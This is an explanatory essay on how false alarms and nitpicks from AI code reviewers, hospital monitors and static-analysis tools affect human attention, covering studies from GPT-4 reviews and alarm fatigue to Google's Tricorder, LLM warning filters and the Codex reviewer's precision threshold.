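Developers who started with GPT-4's review kept an average of 7.1 of the problems it listed and added 4.7 of their own, compared with the 7.7 they found when they started from nothing. Some of the drop from 7.7 to 4.7 is harmless, because GPT-4's review will have included problems that they would have found anyway. But their comments also covered fewer parts of the code, even though their reviews contained more problems. Reviewers who worked without GPT-4 also differed more from one another in which lines they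 commented on.

The planted problems give a rough idea of how many problems developers may have missed because of this. GPT-4's reviews included 42% of them on average, and developers working alone found a median of 50%. Developers who had GPT-4's review also reported a median of 50%. If they had kept all of its correct findings and then found half of the remaining planted problems, they would have reported about 71%.

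This calculation probably exaggerates the loss. If GPT-4 mostly found the problems that people also find easily, the combined total would have been well below 71% even if nobody had been distracted. Still, together with the narrower spread of comments, it suggests that developers searched less thoroughly once they had a review in front of them.

The feedback they got in return was often trivial. Two outside developers rated the problems from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (must be fixed). The planted problems averaged 2.2, the additional ones that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's additional ones averaged 1.6. In one case, GPT-4 called a method's logic sound and suggested adding explanatory comments, although the code was quite clear without them. It also missed a bug that made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

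Even a critique that is entirely true can draw attention away from other code. The review that listed every planted problem also narrowed the range of lines that developers commented on. False claims and nitpicks are worse because they take up the same attention without directing the reader to anything worth finding. Existing comments can also make reviewers more alert. In an earlier experiment with 85 participants, which Tufano and colleagues describe, seeing other people's comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

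The evidence about time is weaker. Developers took longer on average when they were given a review, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. Developers given the fully correct review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who started without one. The extra time can't have gone to refuting false claims, because that review contained none.

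Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers an automated review only after they have finished their own. That wouldn't save time, but it would keep the automated review from interfering with their search for other flaws. The experiment was small and used a model that is now old. Even so, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on code review agents, cites a controlled study with the same findings as a reason not to trust model-written reviews too much.

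### Experiments with criticism known to be false

None of GPT-4's comments were deliberately false. A more direct test would be to show people false criticism of sound work and measure how often they change their verdict, or how long they take to refute the criticism. Few researchers seem to have done this, even in 2025 and 2026.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an early experiment that came close to testing the effect of false critiques. Participants saw political headlines, and some were randomly assigned to also see fact checks by ChatGPT, which made mistakes without being prompted to. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people became less likely to believe the headline. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that a false accusation can lower people's opinion of something sound.

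However, it rests on very few headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that half of the 40 headlines were true and that ChatGPT mislabelled 20% of those, or four headlines. Readers also have less information for judging a headline than for judging a proof or a program, where they may be able to check the alleged flaw directly.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw a model's scores and explanations, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had deliberately changed some of the model's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Of the 26 altered scores they analysed, 17 were too harsh and 9 too generous.

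The raters disagreed with the harsh scores 40% of the time and the generous ones 51% of the time, compared with 10% for the model's scores that were about right. So they missed most of the unfair criticism. They may have been slightly worse at noticing it than at noticing unfair praise, but so few scores were altered that the difference could easily be chance. Larger errors were easier to catch. Raters disagreed with 29% of scores off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

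However, when raters failed to object to a bad score, they rarely changed their own. The raters revised only 21% of their 312 ratings of the affected items, and only 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, moved towards the planted score and away from the correct one.

There are good reasons to expect more harm in other settings. Dong and colleagues' raters had committed to a score before they saw the model's, and were told to verify the model's output, not copy it. OpenAI's labelers saw the critiques before giving any rating. Dong and colleagues also altered scores, which is different from writing a detailed, convincing account of a flaw that isn't there. Even so, their results support letting people form their own opinion first.

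Reading the same critique can make people's ratings more similar. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) warns that AI-written critiques may anchor people's judgment. In its small study, four people rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI-written critique, whereas the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four ratings and no correct answer, we can't tell whether the critique misled anyone, but agreement among people who have read the same critique is weak evidence that the critique was right.

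The form of the criticism also seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with various kinds of help from a fact-checking model. When the fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than raters without help. In those cases, raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for raters without help. When the fact-checker was right, seeing only the evidence raised accuracy to 79.3%, from 71.3% without help.

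These figures combine false accusations against accurate sentences with false approvals of inaccurate ones, so they are only indirect evidence about false criticism. Once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall. Still, the earlier result suggests that a critic could do less damage by quoting the passage it objects to and leaving the verdict to the reader.

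## False alarms from hospital monitors

Hospital monitors sound alarms all day, and most of these alarms need no response. Researchers have counted them, filmed nurses answering them, and tested the effects of changing the monitors' settings. These studies are some of the best evidence on how people treat a warning system that is usually wrong or irrelevant, because nurses work with unreliable alarms for years, while most experiments on critiques last a few hours.

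### A threshold on a noisy signal

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a measurement stays outside set limits for a few seconds. Its software also checks for abnormal rhythms in the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. If the software detects no heartbeat for five or six seconds, it raises an alarm for asystole, a stopped heart.

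The ECG signal is noisy. Brushing one's teeth can produce a pattern that looks like a lethal rhythm, and a weak signal can look like no heartbeat. Narrower limits and shorter delays catch more emergencies but also turn more of this noise into alarms. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023), manufacturers deliberately choose settings with low specificity, which means that the monitor often sounds when nothing is wrong.

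Hospital monitors presumably give so many false alarms because missing an emergency is much worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose missing a cardiac arrest is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the bedside. An alarm is then worth raising whenever the chance of an arrest is above about 0.1%, so a well-set monitor could be wrong hundreds of times for every arrest it catches. But this calculation treats each alarm separately. If unnecessary alarms make nurses slower to answer later ones, each does more harm than a wasted trip. Clinicians call this loss of responsiveness alarm fatigue, and psychologists often call it the "cry wolf" effect.

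### Alarms that are true but need no action

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) avoid the words "true" and "false" because different studies use them differently. They call an alarm valid if it correctly identifies the patient's condition. A valid alarm is actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. An invalid alarm is like a hallucinated flaw in a critique, and a valid alarm that needs no action is like a nitpick.

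They classified 2,445 alarms about patients' conditions at a children's hospital:

| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 24.4% | 61.1% |
| Valid, but no action needed | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |

Most unnecessary alarms in intensive care were true alarms that required no action. Heart-rate alarms there were valid 95% of the time but actionable only 1% of the time. A more accurate sensor would prevent few of these, because the problem is where the alarm limits are set. On the ward, most unnecessary alarms were false, so better sensors could help a lot.

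### A month of alarms at UCSF

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. In 31 days, the monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

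Four nurse scientists reviewed all 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They looked at seven ECG leads, which show the heart's activity from different angles, and at other signals when needed. For example, an asystole alarm was false if the patient's blood pressure kept pulsing. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. When two of them independently reviewed the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

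| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic rhythm that pumps almost no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (no heartbeat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (the same origin, at a moderate rate) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (the same origin, but slow) | 1,260 | 97% |

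One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure is less representative than it looks. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the true alarms didn't matter either. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. That is about one in every 320 ventricular tachycardia alarms, including the false ones. All 12 were life-threatening, however, so Drew and colleagues reject waiting 30 seconds before sounding the alarm. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the 168 alarms and kept all 12.

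Other alarms were for conditions the staff already knew about. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat with an average rate of 130–135 beats a minute, and the hospital's standard upper limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, so the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

A third of the alarms were for premature beats, which the hospital had set to appear only as text. Doctors treated these beats with drugs until a trial published in 1989 linked the treatment to more deaths. The monitors still report the beats, although these alarms have been nitpicks for decades.

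Drew and colleagues couldn't count the emergencies that the monitors missed. But all 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests that month came after multiple alarms, so recall was probably high.

### Whether nurses respond more slowly

Bonafide and colleagues studied whether unnecessary alarms change what nurses do. They mounted up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They measured response time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door. They timed only alarms that could have signalled a life-threatening problem and that sounded when no clinician was in the room.

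They then counted how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours, and compared three groups: 0–29, 30–79, and 80 or more. Nurses took longer to respond in each successive group, both in intensive care and on the ward. The main test compared alarms answered by the same nurse, so a few habitually slow nurses can't explain the result. Across all the timed alarms, the median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

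The researchers didn't assign alarms at random, so this association doesn't show that the alarms caused the delays. Patients with many alarms may be sicker or have busier nurses, and the sample was too small to adjust for either. Delays could also cause alarms, since a loose sensor keeps producing them until somebody fixes it. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four said this made them respond faster.

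A slow response can be reasonable. A nurse who has just checked a patient's loose sensor has a good reason to finish another task before checking it again. The researchers saw very few real emergencies, and they would have needed many to show that the delays harmed patients.

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only one other study that linked the number of alarms to response time. On an adult ward, nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to patients with the most alarms, compared with 45 seconds for those with the fewest. But response time was not associated with exposure to false alarms in particular. The number of interruptions may therefore matter more than how many of them are false, which would also fit a workload explanation.

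Bonafide's group later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a medical unit. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster early in a shift, when they had only one patient, when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm, and when they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention. So nurses don't seem to ignore alarms indiscriminately, and their experience of earlier alarms may affect how they treat the next one.

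Newer evidence is largely inconclusive. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. One might expect a difference if fatigue builds up with exposure, but the survey was small, and nurses who find the alarms hard to bear may choose to work less.

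### Experiments with unreliable alarms

Researchers can control how reliable an alarm is in a laboratory, which makes cause and effect much easier to establish. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had people work on a task while alarms interrupted them. Most participants answered alarms roughly in proportion to how often the alarms were true, a pattern known as probability matching. A minority answered either all of the alarms or none.

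Probability matching is a poor strategy when the alarms are indistinguishable, because then either every alarm is worth answering or none is. It can also cancel out the benefit of a sensitive monitor. Here is an example with made-up numbers, for a nurse who follows the pattern exactly:

| Monitor | Emergencies that trigger an alarm | Alarms that are real | Alarms answered | Emergencies answered |
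|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cautious | 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

The cautious monitor misses far more emergencies than the other one, but a nurse using it reaches four times as many. Real nurses do much better, because they know their patients and can tell one type of alarm from another. The example still shows why a system's recall can be a bad guide to how many problems people end up dealing with.

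False alarms and misses can also affect different behaviours. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. Presumably, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. A programmer complies with a critic by checking the lines it flags and relies on it by skipping the rest.

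In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had participants do a tracking task while watching for system failures with help from an automatic warning. When the warning often missed failures, mainly reliance (trusting that all is well when the warning is silent) suffered. When it often gave false alarms, both reliance and compliance (responding when the warning sounds) suffered, and overall performance was worse. People who had seen many false alarms seemed to lose trust in the whole system, even when it was silent.

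The effect doesn't always appear outside the laboratory. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied recorded warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Many of the warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no less likely to respond to the real ones, and no slower. This comparison is observational too, so the centres may have differed in other ways.

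One possible explanation is that controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and judge a warning almost immediately. By contrast, most alarms in Bonafide's first study sent the nurse a text message containing only the room number and the word "monitor". If this explanation is right, false alarms should do the most damage where people can't easily check them, which may also be why programmers ignore some software warnings.

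### Deaths linked to alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, keeps a database of serious incidents. Its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) lists 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. A separate US Food and Drug Administration database has reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010.

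Hospitals mostly report these events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns that its figures can't show how common the events are or whether they are increasing. The figures also don't show how many deaths false alarms caused. The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but the reports also cite missing or inadequate alarms (30 events) and alarms that staff couldn't hear in all areas (25).

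In 36 events, someone had inappropriately turned off an alarm. When staff do this to escape false alarms, even a sensitive monitor can't alert them to real emergencies. In another case, from 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury when his heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell. The monitor sounded alarms for both, but staff responded only after about an hour, when he had stopped breathing. He had irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

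### Reducing alarms without missing emergencies

Boston Medical Center widened the standard heart-rate limits on its cardiac unit's monitors and adjusted the settings for individual patients. It also moved heart-rate alarms from "warning" to "crisis", the level that requires an immediate response at the hospital. *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. The hospital attributed no adverse events to the change. It later extended the new settings to all 310 of its beds with remote heart monitoring, and alarms from those monitors fell by 60%, according to ECRI, an organisation that studies medical technology safety.

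This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new settings missed nothing. Serious events are rare, so a comparison of one unit before and after the change could easily fail to detect a small increase. The finding of "no adverse events attributed to the change" also depends on somebody recognising that an alarm under the old settings would have helped.

Fewer alarms may not restore nurses' trust. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016) describes a pilot project in one intensive care unit where new default alarm settings and standard training weren't enough to reduce alarm fatigue. Nearly all of the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after the project agreed that unnecessary alarms reduce trust in alarms and lead staff to disable them.

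In a randomised trial in Paine and colleagues' review, some recovery-room patients had monitors that sounded when blood oxygen fell below the usual 90%, and others had monitors that sounded only when it fell below 85%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but 6% of the patients with that limit had low blood oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% of the others. The higher limit presumably prompted staff to act sooner, so at least some of the extra alarms were useful.

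Improving the signal avoids this trade-off. In another randomised trial in the review, disposable ECG wires led to 29% fewer alarms about lost signals than reusable ones, with no adverse outcomes. The software could also make better use of existing signals. Drew and colleagues found a visible heartbeat in at least one ECG lead during 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms. The patient with 45% of the reviewed alarms had weak signals in most leads but a strong one in the chest lead. Drew and colleagues therefore recommend that the software check every lead before it reports a missing heartbeat, though they hadn't tested whether this would also hide real emergencies.

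## Static analysis warnings at Google

Programmers also get automatic warnings that are often wrong or unimportant, but unlike nurses, they can usually stop using the tool. Google's programmers largely ignored one such tool for years. The company then built a system that counts a warning as a false alarm if the programmer does nothing about it. This definition is practical, but it also counts ignored warnings about real bugs as false alarms.

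### Why a tool warns about impossible bugs

Static analysis means using a program to look for bugs in code without running the code. Here is a made-up function that returns the highest rating in a list, or 0 if the list is empty:

```python
def best(ratings):
    if len(ratings) > 0:
        top = max(ratings)
    if len(ratings) > 0:
        return top
    return 0
```

A simple tool might falsely warn that the function could return `top` before giving it a value. That would require the first test to fail and the second to succeed, which is impossible because the two tests are identical and nothing changes the list between them.

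Coverity (2011), a company that sells static analysis tools, used a similar example in a presentation, but with the second test the opposite of the first, so the bad path is possible and the bug is real. To tell the two cases apart, a tool has to work out how the tests are related.

That is easy here but quickly gets harder. Twenty independent tests in a row create over a million paths, and a test may depend on a library whose code the tool can't access. No tool can correctly determine which paths are possible in every program. When a tool can't determine whether a path is possible, it can warn and risk a false alarm, or give no warning and risk missing a bug.

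### Three failed attempts with FindBugs

In 2006, Google began running FindBugs, a free tool that looks for common mistakes in Java programs, over its whole codebase every night. According to the FindBugs website, fewer than half of the tool's warnings are false. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, describe three attempts to get engineers to act on them:

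- A web dashboard listed the warnings, which included hundreds of real bugs. Few engineers visited it because it wasn't part of their normal work.
- A small team sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. This took too much work to continue on a large scale.
- FindBugs posted its warnings as comments on code changes that were awaiting review. Google dropped this in 2011, when it replaced its review software. Unwanted warnings had made engineers lose confidence in the tool, and personal settings meant that colleagues saw different results.

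During the second attempt, hundreds of engineers spent a week in May 2009 reviewing 3,954 warnings. According to Pugh (2012), who led the FindBugs project, they classified more than 81% as something they must or should fix. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Ayewah and Pugh (2010) observed in *The Google FindBugs fixit* that few of the issues seemed to be causing serious problems in production. Many of the warnings were therefore true but not important enough to act on, like the true alarms in intensive care that needed no response.

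Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) report in *Tricorder* that by 2014, only 35 Google developers used the FindBugs command-line tool, and 20 of them used it just once.

### What Tricorder changed

Tricorder, the platform Google launched in July 2013, also shows warnings during code review, when the programmer is still working on the change and a colleague is about to read it. By default, it mostly comments on lines the programmer has just changed. Many warnings come with a suggested fix that the programmer can apply in the review tool.

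Google has a stricter rule for checks that run when a programmer compiles code, because these stop the program from being built. They must produce no effective false positives, and Google fixes every existing case in its codebase before enabling a check. It doesn't show ordinary compiler warnings, because developers ignored them.

Checks shown during code review may produce up to 10% effective false positives. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues say the first author chose this number "somewhat arbitrarily", though they think it suits developers well. New checks must also be easy to understand and act on, and have the potential to improve the code significantly.

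Every warning has a "Not useful" button, which also lets the user report a bug to the author of the check. Reviewers can instead click "Please fix", and programmers can click "Apply fix". Tricorder's team uses these clicks to calculate

not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)

In the 2015 account, a group of checks goes on probation if its rate is 10% or more, and the team may turn it off immediately if the rate is above 25%. In the 2018 account, the team disables any group with a rate above 10% until the author improves it, though permanent removal is rare.

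The overall not-useful rate in 2014 was typically about 5%, or under 4% excluding the checks on probation. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and programmers were applying about 3,000 suggested fixes a day, compared with 250 daily "Not useful" clicks. The formula above gives a not-useful rate of about 3% for these counts. A later book chapter by Google gives an overall effective false-positive rate of just below 5%.

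Clicks on "Not useful" can quickly reveal a faulty check. In 2014, these clicks rose sharply after somebody introduced a bug into the checks on documentation comments. The developer used the click logs and bug reports to find the cause, and released a fix nine weeks after the bug appeared.

### What counts as an effective false positive

As mentioned earlier, an effective false positive is any warning after which the developer took no positive action, whether or not it was correct:

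| | Developer makes a useful change | Developer takes no action |
|---|---|---|
| Warning is correct | Not an effective false positive | Effective false positive |
| Warning is wrong | Not an effective false positive | Effective false positive |

One of Google's checks flags Java code that calls `contains` on a certain kind of table. The method searches the table's values, but programmers often expect it to search the keys. If the programmer did mean to search the values, the warning is wrong. But it may still prompt them to switch to `containsValue`, which does the same thing and is clearer, so Google doesn't count the warning as an effective false positive.

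The opposite happened with a check on a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder `%s`. When programmers used other placeholders, such as `%d`, the check warned that they had supplied too many values. About once a week, somebody reported the warning as wrong because the numbers of placeholders and values matched, but the warning was correct every time. The reports stopped after Google changed the message to explain that only `%s` works.

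A conventional measure of precision would have given this check a perfect score, so it would not have shown any need to rewrite the message. Google's measure also counts nitpicks against a check, since developers tend not to act on them. It doesn't require an expert to judge whether each warning is true, which matters for a system that produced about 93,000 warnings a day in 2015.

### What the clicks leave out

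The not-useful rate counts only clicks, so it can differ from the effective false-positive rate, which also includes warnings that developers ignore. Suppose Tricorder shows 100 warnings, reviewers click "Please fix" on 19 of them, and somebody clicks "Not useful" on one. The not-useful rate is 5%. If developers ignored the other 80, the effective false-positive rate is 81%. If they fixed 60 of those 80 in their own editors without clicking anything, it is 21%.

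Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Developers often fix an issue before a reviewer sees it, and they may ignore a warning without clicking "Not useful". On an average day, 93,000 warnings received only 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the rest were on unchanged lines and never appeared in the review, but the researchers couldn't measure how many warnings people saw. The rate of about 5% is therefore better evidence that few warnings annoyed developers enough to complain than that 95% were useful.

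The measure also can't distinguish a false alarm from a real bug that the developer dismissed. If a check finds serious security holes but most developers don't understand it, it will score the same as a check that invents flaws. Google's bug reports can show the difference, as they did with `%s`, but only if somebody complains and the check's author investigates.

A wrong warning can also be counted as a success. If a programmer believes the earlier false claim that division in `average` drops the fraction, and clicks to apply an unnecessary fix, the click lowers the not-useful rate. Some unnecessary fixes are harmful. Google's chapter gives the example of a warning about code that never runs. A programmer might respond by adding a call to that code, which puts it into use untested.

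Clicks provide no information about bugs the tool missed, and Google accepts that there will be many. Nearly all of its checks examine one function at a time. Most of Google's code runs on its own servers, where a mistake is easy to correct after release. A company that makes medical devices might reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer bugs.

### Why developers leave the tools unused

False alarms are only one reason why developers don't use static analysis. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers and sorted their remarks into five categories:

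| Subject | Developers with complaints |
|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Changing the tool's settings | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 15 |
| The tool's output, including false alarms and the number of warnings | 14 |
| Working with colleagues | 9 |

Many developers wanted a better explanation of the problem and a suggested fix. Some said that false alarms and long lists would bother them less if the tools presented their results better. One described a FindBugs list that lacked context as "a bunch of junk to sift through". The same developer said of tools in general, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it".

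The counts show how many people raised a subject, not how much it affected their decision to use a tool. Sixteen of the 20 participants worked for one large company. The researchers had also told participants about the research goals, which may have influenced the answers. All the participants had used such tools, so the interviews can't explain why other developers never try them.

Google adopted several of the changes these developers wanted, but it did the opposite on personal settings, removing the options for hiding warnings in code review. Users then started to complain about annoying results, which led the team to discover that its C++ checks were also running on files in another language. Developers using that language had simply hidden the warnings. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) cites a finding that 50.8% of the instructions developers had added to suppress warnings no longer suppressed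 anything, but could hide real vulnerabilities later.

### When a good rule has a low fix rate

Amazon has studied a similar measure, the fix rate, which is how often a warning leads to a change before the code review ends. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the fix rate favours problems that are easy to fix. Removing a password from code is usually simple, but replacing a weak encryption method may require changes to another team's program, so a developer who agrees with the warning might still delay the fix.

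*How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* found that, across several projects, developers took a median of 96 days to fix the Coverity warnings they acted on. A count that stops at the end of the review would miss many of those fixes.

Timing also changes the fix rate. Luo and colleagues cite Facebook's finding that developers fixed about 20% of the problems its tool reported separately from their work, and over 70% when they saw the same kinds of findings during code review. By Google's definition, the effective false-positive rate would have fallen from about 80% to under 30% without the tool becoming more accurate.

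A rule's fix rate can even fall because developers have learned from it. One of Amazon's rules warns programmers who open files in a certain way and don't close them. Of the 246 developers who got this warning, 142 (58%) fixed the problem during the review. Later, 62 of them wrote similar code again. 48 got it right without a warning, four fixed it after a warning, and ten were warned but left it unfixed. The fix rate fell to four of the 14 who were warned, or 29%, although most of the 62 no longer made the mistake.

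The fix rates of all five rules in the study settled near 20%, so they were little help in judging which rules were better. Luo and colleagues suggest also counting how often developers follow a rule without a reminder. This might identify rules that developers learn from, but the study had no comparison group, and some of the 48 developers may already have known how to close files. Developers can also learn to follow a mistaken rule.

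*False positives over time* (Chou, 2005) describes how false warnings make up a growing share of a tool's results each time it scans the same code, because developers fix the real bugs and leave the false warnings in place. This is the base-rate effect again, and it is another reason to show only warnings about new changes.

### Filtering warnings with language models

Developers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, have to review every warning from an internal tool called BkCheck. Each review takes about ten minutes, and a second person checks any warning the developer calls false. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested whether language models could filter these warnings. Their data set had 328 false warnings and 105 real bugs, and they estimate that over 90% of all BkCheck's warnings are false. Google's developers would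 probably have abandoned a tool with so many false warnings.

The best method, LLM4PFA, combines a language model with static analysis. The analysis extracts the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the alleged bug, and the model looks up relevant code and judges whether those conditions can all hold together. For the `best` function, the list would have to be both empty and not empty, so LLM4PFA should discard the warning.

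| Filter | Real bugs kept | False alarms removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every warning false | 0% | 100% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4, simple prompt | 83% | 26% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4, step-by-step prompt | 94% | 25% | 42% |
| LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 75% | 98% | 93% |
| LLM4PFA with DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| LLM4PFA with Qwen-3-Coder | 79% | 98% | 94% |

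Du and colleagues define recall as the share of real bugs that a filter keeps. LLM4PFA's recall was 75–88%, below the 90% that the company expected, so it threw away too many correct warnings. This recall excludes bugs that BkCheck never reported, so if BkCheck missed any, the share of all bugs that reach a developer is lower.

The accuracy of 93–94% is less impressive than it sounds, since a filter that discarded everything would score 76%. The Qwen version of LLM4PFA also scores higher than the Claude version, although the Claude version is better for a company that cares most about missed bugs. Judging by the percentages, the Qwen version lost about 22 real bugs and left 7 false alarms, while the Claude version lost 13 and left 20. Reading the 13 extra false alarms would take two to four hours, which seems worthwhile to keep nine more real bugs.

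Still, LLM4PFA was much better at telling real bugs from false alarms. With Claude, its d′ was 2.7, compared with about 0.3 for the simple prompt. The only filters that kept at least 90% of the real bugs used step-by-step prompts, and they removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. Du and colleagues suggest that LLM4PFA could replace one of the two rounds of human review, but not both. Some of these researchers had developed LLM4PFA, so an independent test would be useful.

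A filter may lose fewer real bugs if the model doesn't make the final decision. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a language model helps focus a precise analysis on a small part of the program, and a warning is removed only if the analysis shows that the reported error can't occur. On 200 warnings about Android drivers, this method removed 49–64% of the 160 false alarms, depending on the model, and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. Methods that let the model decide lost real bugs with every model tested. With only 40 bugs, the result is still consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 7%.

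Improving the original checks can also reduce false alarms. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), changes to the rules of CodeQL, a widely used security tool, removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept seven of eight real vulnerabilities. Eight vulnerabilities are too few to estimate how often the new rules would miss real ones.

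## OpenAI's Codex code reviewer

Google kept false alarms rare so that programmers would keep reading its warnings. OpenAI made the same choice for the code reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer is a language model that comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that they had accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision because people bypass a safety tool that is slow, noisy or cumbersome, even if it works well technically.

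According to the post, CriticGPT shaped the team's methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. Contractors read CriticGPT's critiques as their job, whereas a programmer with a deadline can ignore the reviewer's comments. The post doesn't describe a test in which developers abandoned a noisier version of the reviewer, so the best evidence for this argument is still the history of tools like FindBugs.

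### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post the findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The reader pays the cost of checking whether or not the comment is right. Suppose a bug would cost a team 60 minutes if nobody caught it. Checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 10, perhaps in lost concentration and pointless edits. If the comment has a probability p of being correct, its expected value in minutes is

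60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15

This is positive when p is above 15/70, or about 21%. In general, a comment is worth posting when

p > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

With the same costs for checking and false alarms, the threshold depends on how bad the problem is:

| Problem | Cost saved | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a comment | 2 minutes | Never worth posting |
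| Small bug | 20 minutes | 50% |
| Ordinary bug | 60 minutes | 21% |
| Serious bug | 4 hours | 6% |
| Major outage | 40 hours | 0.6% |

A possible severe bug justifies a comment even when the evidence is much weaker than a minor bug would require, because missing it would do far more harm than checking a false alarm. A heart monitor may sound many false alarms for each cardiac arrest for the same reason. A minor typo isn't worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes more time than the typo would ever waste. Trębacz and colleagues give the similar example of a typo in somebody's personal research notebook.

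A less certain comment can be worth posting if it comes with evidence that is quick to check. If the reviewer supplies a failing test that takes one minute to run, a comment about an ordinary bug needs only a 16% probability of being correct. Other comments take much longer to check. Trębacz said in a talk that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour that it was right. When checking takes that long, the expected benefit of a comment about an ordinary bug matches the effort of checking it only if the comment is certain to be correct.

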